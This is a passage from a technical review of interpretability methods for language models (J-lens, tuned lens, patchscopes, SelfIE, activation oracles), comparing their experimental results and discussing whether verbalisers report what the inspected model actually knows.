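One prompt asks indirectly for the colour of Mars. With the J-lens, the top token in the middle layers goes from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onwards, and "Mars" appears only further down its lists. A researcher using only the tuned lens might conclude that the model skips identifying the planet.

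To measure this more broadly, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six kinds of prompt for which they knew an intermediate concept in advance. The concept was absent from the prompt and different from the predicted output. They then checked how near the top of each lens's list it came at any layer, and separately how well each lens agreed with the model's next-token prediction:

| Lens | Vector passed to the output step | Finding the intermediate concept | Agreeing with the model's next token |
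|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $h_\ell$ | second | second through most of the model |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | worst | best |
| J-lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | best | worst through most of the model |

The two rankings are exactly opposite. The J-lens beat the logit lens only modestly on multi-step factual questions and word associations, but by a large margin on the other four kinds of prompt, which included arithmetic and poetry. The tuned lens found almost nothing on word associations and poetry. In both, the readout came from a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept.

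The review attributes the gap between the tuned lens and the J-lens to what their matrices measure. The tuned lens's fitted map captures everything that usually accompanies "basketball" by the final layer, including results the model has yet to compute. The J-lens uses the Jacobian, which measures the effect of a nudge towards "basketball" too tiny to set off much further computation. This explanation seems intuitively right, although the theory complicates it.

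Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether the model uses these concepts. On multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Some of this advantage is to be expected, because the J-lens picks directions by their effect on the output. Swapping one intermediate concept for another is a harder test, because the output has to change to one particular new answer. Swaps worked substantially more often with J-lens directions than with the others on all three Claude models tested. Barez and colleagues also see usefulness for interventions as a main advantage of the J-lens over its predecessors, which are primarily decoding tools.

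The J-lens doesn't work at every depth. In Sonnet 4.5, its readouts were mostly noise for the first third of the layers. From about layer 38 to layer 92, they contained concepts that often persisted over several positions, and in the last few layers all three lenses converged on the next token. In one experiment that shows this shift, the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. At the "ook" in "crookedly", the J-lens gave "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers.

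The noise in the early layers could mean that they contain no such concepts, or that the J-lens fails there just as the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a change at layer 38 without using the J-lens. They blended the input vectors of two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions. In early layers the activation shifted gradually from one country to the other. From around layer 38 it stayed close to one of them and then jumped. Something does seem to change in the model at that depth, but this doesn't rule out readable concepts before it. (Even within the middle band, much of what the model uses never appears in a J-lens readout.)

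The J-lens is also limited by its vocabulary. It has one direction per token, so "prompt injection" can only show up as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to put the two together. At some positions, Gurnee and colleagues could make no sense of the top tokens, and they don't know why.

### GPT-2 and Qwen

A test posted on an online forum seems to contradict these results. It compared how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token that the model predicted next, using 60 prompts and the two smallest versions of GPT-2. In GPT-2 Small, the logit lens typically ranked that token higher at all 11 layers. In GPT-2 Medium, it did so at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the typical ranks differed by one.

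In the early layers of GPT-2 Small, the J-lens typically ranked the model's prediction in the thousands, while the logit lens kept it within the top 43. Using 150 short texts for the J-lens instead of the original 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text, where activations are often atypical, improved the J-lens's ranks in early layers about twentyfold, but the logit lens still did better everywhere.

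This tests agreement with the next token, though, and Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens to be the worst of the three on that measure in their own model, so the two sets of results agree.

A lens can also score well on this measure by listing common tokens, whatever the activation contains, because those tokens are often the correct prediction. When the forum test kept only the largest 1% of the entries in $J$, the J-lens then won at 7 of the 11 layers, but its top tokens were commas, spaces and other filler. Only nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts.

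A second measure in the same test, closer to the J-lens's purpose, was the probability each lens gave to the next five tokens of the text. The J-lens again did worse than the logit lens. In GPT-2 Small, it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability. In GPT-2 Medium, the gap grew with distance, from a factor of about 140 for the next token to about 1,400 for the fifth.

This is a fair warning against describing the J-lens as a forecast of upcoming text, but it doesn't test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts. The J-lens produces one list for all later positions, so it can't give one prediction for the next token and another for the fifth. Much upcoming text also consists of words like "the", which no intermediate step of reasoning is about. Testing the original claim on GPT-2 would require questions that the model answers by way of a known intermediate concept, and a model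 this small may not be able to answer many of those. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, so there may be less drift for $J$ to correct.

The replication in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* tested for intermediate concepts. The reviewer and two collaborators used 25 prompts to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from a different developer. They had to write new questions that this weaker model could answer.

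With the J-lens, the team found and changed the expected concepts in multilingual prompts, and the tests with misspelt words also succeeded. The association test scored poorly, but the team counted it as a success because each question allowed only one correct answer and related words ranked much higher than other words. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because of mistakes in the experiment or the model's weaker abilities.

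On multi-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the final answer always worked better. The intermediate swap may have had an effect simply because the directions for "France" and "Paris" are similar, so changing one partly changes the other. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the model reasons in steps. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues had found that swapping the intermediate concept worked better in the middle layers.

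According to the review, the core claims have been replicated. The narrower claim that the J-lens reveals intermediate steps better than the logit lens has strong evidence for Anthropic's models but patchy evidence for Qwen.

The Qwen experiments also happened to show how much the vocabulary matters. Qwen has single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, such as "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the J-lens readout when the model read puns, crossword clues and lines that might be poetry. Pushing activations away from these tokens made the model miss more of the puns, although the team considers this finding preliminary. An English-language model might well do something similar, but a J-lens could hardly show it without a token for the phrase.

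### What the averaging keeps

The average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any actual prompt, as Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out. The toy model shows how odd the result can be. Suppose that in half of all prompts the later layers swap the first and third coordinates, and in the other half they change nothing. The average is

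$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0.5\\0&1&0\\0.5&0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The average turns the activation (1, 0.2, 1.2) into (1.1, 0.2, 1.1), so "cat" and "bond" tie at 2.2, although one of them leads by 0.4 in every real prompt. The average also sends the vector (1, 0, −1) to zero, so the J-lens shows nothing for it. That vector strongly affects the choice between "cat" and "bond" in every prompt, but its effects cancel in the average because they have opposite directions in the two halves of the prompts.

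Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a general account of which directions survive. For a vector $v$ of length 1, they write the size of the J-lens's response as a product of three factors:

$$\lVert Jv\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the vector's effect on the final activations. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, $\rho_\tau$, is high if the effect points the same way at successive positions, and context coherence, $\rho_c$, is high if it points the same way in different contexts. In the toy model, (1, 0, −1) has a context coherence of zero.

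They tested the account on small two-layer transformers trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence depended on three hidden variables, which differed in how long they lasted, how fast they changed or how consistently they appeared in the text. The J-lens nearly always ranked the variables in the order the account predicted. These are toy models, but the account also fits the larger ones. A document's topic has a similar effect over many positions and should remain after averaging, while a word's part of speech matters only briefly and should mostly average out. The instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits also applied at every position of the copied sentence, which may be why "orange" showed up so clearly.

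An earlier analysis goes some way towards reuniting the J-lens with fitted maps. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat the average of the present and future final activations as a function $f$ of the current activation. If activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian of $f$ is exactly the slope of the best straight-line fit:

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

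The contrast between nudging and fitting would then disappear, at least for a map fitted to the same target. (The tuned lens has a different target, namely the output probabilities at the current position.)

A one-dimensional example shows why the Gaussian condition matters. Let $f(h) = h^3$, with slope $3h^2$. If $h$ is standard normal, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from Gaussian, because a few coordinates are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that departures from the Gaussian case cause errors. They find that these errors are larger in earlier layers of Qwen3-8B, and suggest this as a reason the J-lens fails there.

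Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. Some are pairs of nearby positions, and others involve a few positions that influence, or are influenced by, many others. When they kept only the strongest 20% of pairs, the correct intermediate concept reached the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7.

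The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced later in 2026, also tries to stop unhelpful positions from blurring the average. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, describe how it works and use it to decode finetuned models. It sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each. It then combines the eight matrices into one:

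$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\,J_{\ell,i}$$

The weights $w$ can be negative. A modified backward pass also reduces the noise in the Jacobians. Ayonrinde and Lindsey chose the weights using questions with known intermediate steps. For example, one question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, and the lens should give "heart". The J++-lens produces better readouts than the J-lens, but a high score on such questions is no longer independent evidence that it shows how the model works, because it was built using them.

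### Three readings of one vector

The researcher who decoded "cake" from an activation difference $v$ could use any of these lenses, but each would measure something different. Leaving normalisation aside, the logit lens computes $W_U v$, the effect of adding $v$ just before the output step. The tuned lens computes $W_U A_\ell v$, since its constant term cancels in a difference. This gives the words that the model tends to output when its activations lean in the direction of $v$, whether or not $v$ causes them. The J-lens computes $W_U J_\ell v$, which estimates the average effect of adding $v$ at its own layer, including the resulting changes in later layers.

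The J-lens comes closest to showing what the finetuning change makes the model more likely to say. It could still miss an effect that depends on context, such as a tendency to recommend cake at birthdays and warn against it at the dentist's.

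## What does a patchscope compute?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens can only produce a list of single tokens. A patchscope puts the vector back into a running model, which can then write a whole phrase or sentence about it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe the procedure in four steps:

1. Run the inspected model $M$ on a source prompt $S$, and save the activation $h$ at position $i$ and layer $\ell$.
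2. Apply a mapping $f$ to $h$. Usually $f$ leaves the vector as it is.
3. Start running a target model $M^*$ on a target prompt $T$. At layer $\ell^*$, overwrite the activation at position $i^*$ with $f(h)$.
4. Let the remaining layers run, and generate text as usual.

In symbols, with a bar for the second run, step 3 is

$$\bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^{\ell})$$

The verbaliser, the model that writes the text, is often the inspected model itself but can be a larger one. The target prompt $T$, which Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) call an inspection prompt, normally contains a placeholder such as "x" for the activation to overwrite. If the activation comes from the final "of" in the Colosseum prompt, the verbaliser can't attend to the word "Colosseum". It can use only that one vector from the original run, the other words of $T$, and what it learned in training.

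The logit lens is the special case in which $f$ does nothing and $\ell^*$ is the last layer. No layers are left to run after the insertion, so the only remaining step is the output step, and the wording of $T$ makes no difference. The other lenses fit the same scheme with different mappings:

| Method | Target prompt | Mapping | Target layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | irrelevant | none | last |
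| Tuned lens | irrelevant | $A_\ell h + b_\ell$ | last |
| J-lens | irrelevant | $J_\ell h$ | last |
| Token identity | repeated words | none | same as source |
| Attribute extraction | "The largest city in x" | none | every layer in turn |
| Entity description | names with descriptions, then "x" | none | same as source |

The last three rows are designs that Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested.

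### Token identity

Google Research's blog post *Patchscopes* gives the token identity prompt as "cat->cat; 135->135; hello->hello; ?". The activation goes in at the question mark. The words are random and only set up a pattern of repetition, which should lead the verbaliser to turn the activation into a token.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used this design to estimate a model's next-token prediction from its intermediate layers. They tried it on four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. From about layer 10 upwards it did better than both the logit lens and a tuned lens, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. Before layer 10 all the methods did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead. (This tuned lens was a simpler version than the one Belrose and colleagues trained. It was a least-squares fit to the final activation, not to the output probabilities.)

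The improvement makes sense, because an activation patched in at the layer it came from is in the coordinates that the next layer normally receives, so representational drift does much less harm. But a patchscope also runs the later layers, which neither lens does, and those layers may compute part of the prediction.

Prompts with five other random sets of examples gave similar results, especially in the upper layers. Inserting the activation into a prompt that contained only padding generally worked less well.

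### Attribute extraction

One can test whether an activation contains a particular fact by inserting the activation into a prompt for that fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at "States" from passages that mention the United States, inserted it at "x" in "The largest city in x", and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens.

They compared the patchscope with trained probes on 12 kinds of fact, using the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The patchscope was significantly more accurate on six of the 12 and significantly less accurate on one, although it needed no training data. For a company's CEO, the patchscope scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. For whether a substance is solid, liquid or gas, the patchscope scored 91.9% and the probe 73.8%.

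The CEO comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe, which could only choose among answers in its training set. Few people run two companies, so the right name was usually missing from that set. The verbaliser could produce any name, and it had certainly learned the answers, because the researchers kept only facts that GPT-J could complete by itself.

The scoring rule also favoured the patchscope. An answer counted as correct if *any* target layer produced it, so the patchscope had one 20-token attempt per layer, while the probe had a single guess. This could matter a lot with only three possible answers, since ten independent random guesses among solid, liquid and gas would include the right one 98% of the time. Neighbouring layers give similar outputs, so the real advantage must be smaller, but a researcher using one readout would not get 91.9% accuracy. Luck is a much less plausible explanation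 for the CEO results, because random guessing would not produce the right name half the time.

The same paper applies an even more generous version of this rule to two-step questions, such as "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". The researchers moved the activation from the end of the question to the position just before "the company", so that the model could use its answer to the first step. The model then answered 50% of 46 questions correctly, compared with 19.57% normally and 35.71% when told to think step by step. But a question counted as solved if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 40-layer model has 1,600 combinations. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right.

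Later work shows that a patchscope can succeed on a question even when very few of its readouts contain the answer. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct questions such as where the author of *The Republic* was born. They then looked for the unstated intermediate answer, here "Plato", in ten patchscope readouts from each layer and token. An ordinary patchscope found the intermediate answer at least once for 56.4% of 500 questions. On the questions where both it and an improved version succeeded, only 0.38% of the ordinary patchscope's readouts contained the intermediate answer, so someone who didn't already know what to look for would have had a hard time identifying it.

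### Entity description

The third prompt is a short list of names and descriptions. It begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", continues with an entry for Samsung, and ends with "x". The verbaliser should then describe whatever the inserted activation stands for.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and read the activation at the last token of the name:

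| Layer | Start of the generated description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" |

At first the readout describes only Wales. Attention then brings in more of the preceding words, until the activation identifies the person. A lens would struggle to show this, because these are early layers and "the wife of the Prince of Wales" is not a token. Each activation was inserted at the layer it came from, so the layer 6 activation passed through fewer layers afterward than the layer 1 activation. The extra detail at layer 6 is therefore unlikely to come from extra processing after the insertion.

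The pattern also held across 200 very popular and 200 obscure subjects. The generated descriptions became more like Wikipedia's over about the first five layers, then slowly got worse. The descriptions of obscure subjects were much poorer throughout.

The method itself may cause the later decline. With "Paris Hilton", Vicuna's readouts went from a type of pasta to the hotel chain to the socialite, but from layer 7 onwards they were descriptions such as "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. An insertion at layer 7 leaves the activations for "x" at layers 1 to 6 unchanged. As the verbaliser generates more text, the new positions can attend to those activations, so part of the information they receive is about the letter x.

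### What the later layers can add

When Vicuna processed "Will Smith", the readout at layer 1 continued "Smith" with "sonian" and described a national museum in Washington. The activation at that layer probably encoded little more than "Smith", and the verbaliser completed it with something familiar. Nothing suggests that Vicuna represented the Smithsonian. The same design applied to Pythia 12B gave Smith & Wesson, the firearms manufacturer.

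Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The insertion cuts off the source prompt, so nothing more can come from there, but the layers after the insertion can add information of their own. A successful readout shows that the verbaliser can get from the activation to the answer. It doesn't show that the activation already contained the answer. In the attribute test, for example, the activation at "States" might encode only which country it is, with the verbaliser recalling New York from its own knowledge. (Separating the two requires experiments on whose knowledge the readout reports.)

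### SelfIE

The method most similar to patchscopes is SelfIE ("self-interpretation of embeddings"), which Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024) developed at about the same time. It has a chat model summarise an activation as if it were a message. The user's turn contains five placeholder tokens, and the model's reply begins "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". The activation overwrites all five placeholders at layer 3, whichever layer it came from. SelfIE is therefore a patchscope with an instruction as its target prompt and a fixed, early target layer.

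Chen and colleagues noticed that the model often kept writing after it had described the activation. If the readout is "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", the activation may have encoded only Mount Everest. Their relevancy score compares each word's probability with and without the insertion:

$$P(t_i \mid T, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid T, t_{<i})$$

Here $t_i$ is the word being scored and $t_{<i}$ is the readout up to that point. If the insertion raises the probability of "Everest" from almost nothing to 60%, "Everest" scores about 0.6. If "attraction" has a probability of 80% after "a popular tourist" with or without the insertion, it scores zero. A zero doesn't prove that the activation lacked the information, because the activation might have encoded a fact that the preceding words already made predictable.

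Their main test used descriptions of game worlds in which an object could be in one of two states, such as open or closed. They took the activation at the object's last mention and prompted the verbaliser to choose between the two states. It was right about 60% to 80% of the time, similar to a probe trained on 100 examples. Guessing between two options would be right about 50% of the time, so the lower end of that range isn't impressive.

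The test also showed that some failures come from the verbaliser. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters gave neither of the two options in 27% of cases, compared with 4% for the 70-billion version. When Chen and colleagues excluded these cases, the small models did about as well as the large one. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) point out in *Lenses* that an unintelligible readout could come from the inspected model, the verbaliser or the prompt. They suggest trying the same activation in several verbalisers.

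### Changing the layer or the prompt

The target layer has to be early enough for the remaining layers to process the inserted vector. In the SelfIE test, inserting before layer 20 of the 70-billion-parameter model generally gave better accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest that information inserted later can't reach the last position in time to affect the answer. In the attribute tests by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, the most successful combinations had both source and target layers in the first half of the model. Activations from late layers worked less well, perhaps because by then the model has shifted from representing the subject to predicting the next word.

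Changing the prompt can change the readout even more. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models short texts about things in unusual colours, such as purple broccoli, and inserted the activation at "broccoli" into the question "The color of x is green or purple?" They chose objects for which each model strongly preferred the usual colour. Llama 2 7B gave the colour from the text only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. Across four models, readouts were on average 18.84% less faithful for such objects than for objects without a strong preference.

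They then replaced the question with a series of statements about the colours of other objects, ending in "the color of x is". Llama 2's score fell from 37% to 5%. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the new prompt didn't give the verbaliser two options to choose between. But a researcher who used only the second prompt might have concluded that the activations hardly encoded colour. On a similar task about people's ages, where there are fewer possible answers, the score rose from 50% to 56%.

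To correct for the verbaliser's expectations, Gong and colleagues run the target prompt a second time with the ordinary word "broccoli" in place of "x". They combine the logits from the two runs as

$$(1+\beta)\,\text{logit}_{\text{inserted}} - \beta\,\text{logit}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the run with the insertion gives "green" 3 and "purple" 2, and the ordinary run gives them 4 and 1. With $\beta = 1$, "green" ends up with 2 and "purple" with 3, so the answer changes to purple. On the series of colour statements, the correction raised Llama 2's score from 5% to 52%. However, the right answer in these tests was always the less expected one, and subtracting the expected answer is bound to help with that. The result doesn't tell us how often the method would turn green broccoli purple.

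Two reasonable prompts can produce different kinds of readout from the same direction. *Self-explaining SAE features* (Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues, 2024) used patchscopes to label directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions, ideally one per concept. One direction responded to words starting with "Char". A prompt for the meaning of the word "X" produced readouts about gifts or something charming, apparently from "charity" and "charming". A prompt to repeat "X" four times was better at recovering the letters.

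### Scale

Unlike the logit lens, a patchscope is usually sensitive to the length of the vector. Suppose one inserts $sh$, where $s$ is the scale. The next attention step reads a normalised copy of the vector, so it produces the same update $u$ whatever $s$ is. But it adds that update to the full vector:

$$sh + u$$

If $h$ and $u$ are equally long, then at $s = 0.1$ the update is ten times as long as the inserted vector and may obscure it. At $s = 10$ the update hardly changes the inserted vector, and later layers have trouble processing it.

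This fits Kharlapenko and colleagues' finding that small scales gave a range of contradictory explanations, while large ones gave empty phrases about a word "used to refer to something specific". Jacobi and Niv (2025), in *Superscopes*, had similar trouble with the updates from single feed-forward layers, which they think are too weak for a patchscope to read unscaled. For an update at the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers", the readout was "Chemical Compound" at a scale of 3, "Rock band" at 9 and "Band from California" at 12. The study is small, and we can rule out "Chemical Compound" only because we already know the band, which we couldn't do with an unfamiliar vector.

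Pepper and colleagues give a more worrying example, from a sparse autoencoder for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At scales of 1, 2 and 3, a patchscope described the same direction as a small hill, an alarm and a formal meeting. The direction actually responds to code that handles events, such as a mouse click. All three descriptions were fluent, and nothing in the wording gave away that they were wrong. (Pepper and colleagues say that they picked an extreme case.)

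Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to choose the scale without knowing the correct explanation. They generated explanations at 32 scales and ranked them by two signs that the vector had affected the verbaliser. They measured how similar the activation at the end of the prompt was to the inserted direction, and how concentrated the verbaliser's probabilities were for the first word of its answer. For about 54% of directions, at least one of the top three explanations agreed with an existing automatic label. Those labels were unreliable. In a hand check of 100 disagreements, only the patchscope was right in 33 cases and only the label in 9. Under a stricter standard for the patchscope's wording, the counts were 20 and 21.

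Pepper and colleagues instead train the mapping $f$ on vectors with known descriptions and leave the model itself unchanged. Their simplest useful version is

$$f(h) = a h + b$$

with one number $a$ and one vector $b$. Training $a$ alone barely reduced the prediction error on the descriptions, from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding $b$ brought it down to 1.79. Since $b$ is the same for every $h$, it can't carry any information about which vector is being read, and part of what it contributes is the style of the descriptions. When Pepper and colleagues inserted a zero vector, the model still wrote a generic description of the kind it had seen in training.

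Their test on Wikipedia topics is better evidence that the mapping helps with content. They took activations from prompts of the form "Tell me about [topic]", subtracted the average, and checked whether the readout was closer to the right topic than to any other. Even with six scales to choose from, the untrained patchscope succeeded for only 1.3% of topics. The simple mapping reached 79.4%, and a full matrix reached 93.7%. However, both mappings were trained on other vectors of the same kind. The simple mapping reached less than 9% when it was trained on sparse autoencoder directions instead.

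An activation difference, such as the one in which the researcher found "cake", usually has no known descriptions to train on. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* has a language model pick, from 30 scales, the one that gives the largest set of related tokens. When the paper compared three models in this role, none consistently chose larger or smaller scales, but their choices agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.65. The criterion is also risky because it favors lists of tokens that share a theme, whether or not the theme is the right one.

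## Does a patchscope report what the inspected model knows?

When a researcher asks a patchscope for the largest city in "States" and gets "New York City", the answer may come from the inspected model's knowledge, or from the verbaliser's own knowledge of a country it identified from the activation. The verbaliser may also have got almost nothing from the activation and named a famous city because the researcher asked for a city.

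In the first case alone, the readout gives the researcher information about the inspected model that she couldn't get from the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call this privileged information in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They tested whether verbalisers provide it, mostly using the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Ministral.

### Answers without activations

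Li and colleagues first tested how well a model could answer the questions without the activations. They took six kinds of fact from earlier patchscope tests, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, and gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text followed by the question. Llama got 64% right this way, compared with 38% using the patchscope. Ministral got 68% right this way and 27% using the patchscope.

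They also tested LIT (Latent Interpretation Tuning), a verbaliser that Pan, Chen and Steinhardt developed. LIT receives the activations from every position in the text, not just one. It was trained on LatentQA, which pairs activations from conversations with questions such as "How will the assistant express itself?" and their answers. LIT scored 64% on Llama and 61% on Ministral, so it did no better than a model that only read the text.

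A patchscope unsurprisingly scores lower than a model with the whole text, because it has only one vector to work from. Its scores are also unstable. When Li and colleagues ran the same Llama tests one after another instead of in parallel, the patchscope's average rose from 38% to 49%. The comparison with the full-text model shows that a high score on these questions is no evidence of privileged information, because the questions don't require any. It doesn't show that patchscopes ignore the activation.

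A verbaliser never sees the text, but it might still answer from it if the text can be recovered from the activations. To test this, Li and colleagues trained separate models to reconstruct the text from layer 15 activations. The reconstructions were nearly word for word when the models had the activations from all positions. With a single activation, they kept the gist but not the names. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

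An ordinary Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With reconstructions from all positions, it matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. With reconstructions from one activation, the best reconstruction model gave 44% accuracy on currencies, against 31% for the patchscope, but only 49% on athletes' sports, against 73%. So a verbaliser could get many of its answers by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge. Testing whether it does requires a case where that knowledge doesn't help.

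### Invented people

Li and colleagues built such a case by finetuning the inspected model on biographies of 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. The verbaliser does not train on these biographies. The inspected model then reads "My name is" followed by one of the names, and the verbaliser has to supply that person's attributes.

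The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the original, the attributes fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. PersonaQA-Shuffled reassigns the attributes, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In PersonaQA-Fantasy, everything is made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball.

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original version, but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version. Li and colleagues then took the same kind of activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts and scored LIT's answers against the *original* countries. The answers matched 94% of the time. The inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz was French, but the verbaliser kept giving the countries that people's names suggested.

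On PersonaQA-Fantasy, both the patchscope and LIT scored zero on all six attributes, even though the inspected model had learned many of the facts. When Li and colleagues gave it sentences to complete, such as "x is from", it got between 50% and 92% right, depending on the attribute.

The zero is striking, but it has more than one possible explanation. The model used what it had learned when a sentence required it, but "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't depend on his favourite sport, so the activations may have contained little about it. A verbaliser that had never seen the word "Zephyrball" would also have to spell it out from the activation, which is hard. The shuffled version is fairer in this respect because its answers are ordinary words.

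### Lucky guesses

The patchscope seemed to do better on the shuffled version. It got 24% of sports and 27% of board games right, although it got almost no foods or drinks. The reason is probably the scoring rule from the earlier patchscope tests, which accepts a right answer from any target layer. If each of $n$ outputs has an independent probability $p$ of being right by luck, the probability of at least one hit is

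$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the output at each of 32 layers has a 1% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one is right for a given question is about 28%, or somewhat less because real outputs are not independent. Luck helps more with sports and board games, because few are popular, than with foods, because there are very many possible ones.

Li and colleagues checked this by asking a model that was given no activations the same question once per layer, with a different random seed each time. It got 19% of both sports and board games right, but no foods or drinks. The remaining gap of 5 to 8 points could reflect privileged information, but they attributed it to the text-only model's wordiness, since only the first 20 tokens of an answer counted.

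### When the verbaliser knows more

Li and colleagues next finetuned the verbaliser on the fantasy world as well. For this they used a larger set of 200 people, with at most ten possible values per attribute. In a last test they swapped the roles, so that the verbaliser had learned about the invented people and the inspected model was an ordinary Llama that had never heard of them. These are the accuracies, averaged over the six attributes:

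| Inspected model trained on the fantasy world | Verbaliser trained on it | Patchscope | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0% | 0% |
| yes | yes | 35% | 24% |
| no | yes | 37% | 27% |

In the bottom row, the inspected model had not learned the answers, so a faithful verbaliser should score zero. Instead, both methods did about as well as when the inspected model had learned them. Accuracy depended on what the verbaliser had learned and hardly at all on what the inspected model had.

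Some of these answers must be guesses, since a single random pick from ten equally common values is right 10% of the time, but that doesn't make the method reliable. A probe trained on the inspected model's activations scored between 18% and 38%, little better than LIT, so the activations may have contained little to read. Li and colleagues also note that they used small models and mainly tested question answering.

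### Activation oracles

The obvious reply is that LIT was trained narrowly and an ordinary patchscope isn't trained at all. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are LatentQA questions, such as one about the tone of an assistant told to act like a pirate. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the verbaliser predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations it receives.

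A patchscope overwrites the placeholder's activation, but an oracle adds to it. For a placeholder activation $h$ and an inserted vector $v$, the result is

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The inserted part always has the same length as $h$, so nobody has to search for a good scale. All the training activations come from the original model, and the oracle reads finetuned copies without further training, so it can't have learned their secrets beforehand.

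Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of PersonaQA-Shuffled, with 100 people, to answer an earlier version of the criticism by Li and colleagues. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without training to about 14% with the full training data. On Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%, though there the amount of training made no clear difference. The untrained score gives a rough idea of how far guessing gets, so the oracles do seem to read something. It isn't much, considering that the finetuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people correctly. (The same models dropped to near chance when the questions were rephrased as yes-or-no questions, so their knowledge may have been too brittle for this to be a fair test.)

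A different test used models finetuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word appeared nowhere in the text, so recovering the text would not be enough to name it.

Oracles can take that shortcut on ordinary questions about a text, and Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think that LatentQA encourages it. LatentQA may even teach oracles to guess, because its questions are about details that the activations may not contain. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second half that would be hard to answer from the text of the first half. Training on these questions, along with several smaller changes, raised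 the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The improved oracles still frequently made things up.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the shortcut explicit. Its system first reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate, frozen model then answers questions about the reconstruction. A reader can at least see what the answer is based on. But because the system aims to recover the input, it will not reveal much that the input lacks.

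### Natural language autoencoders

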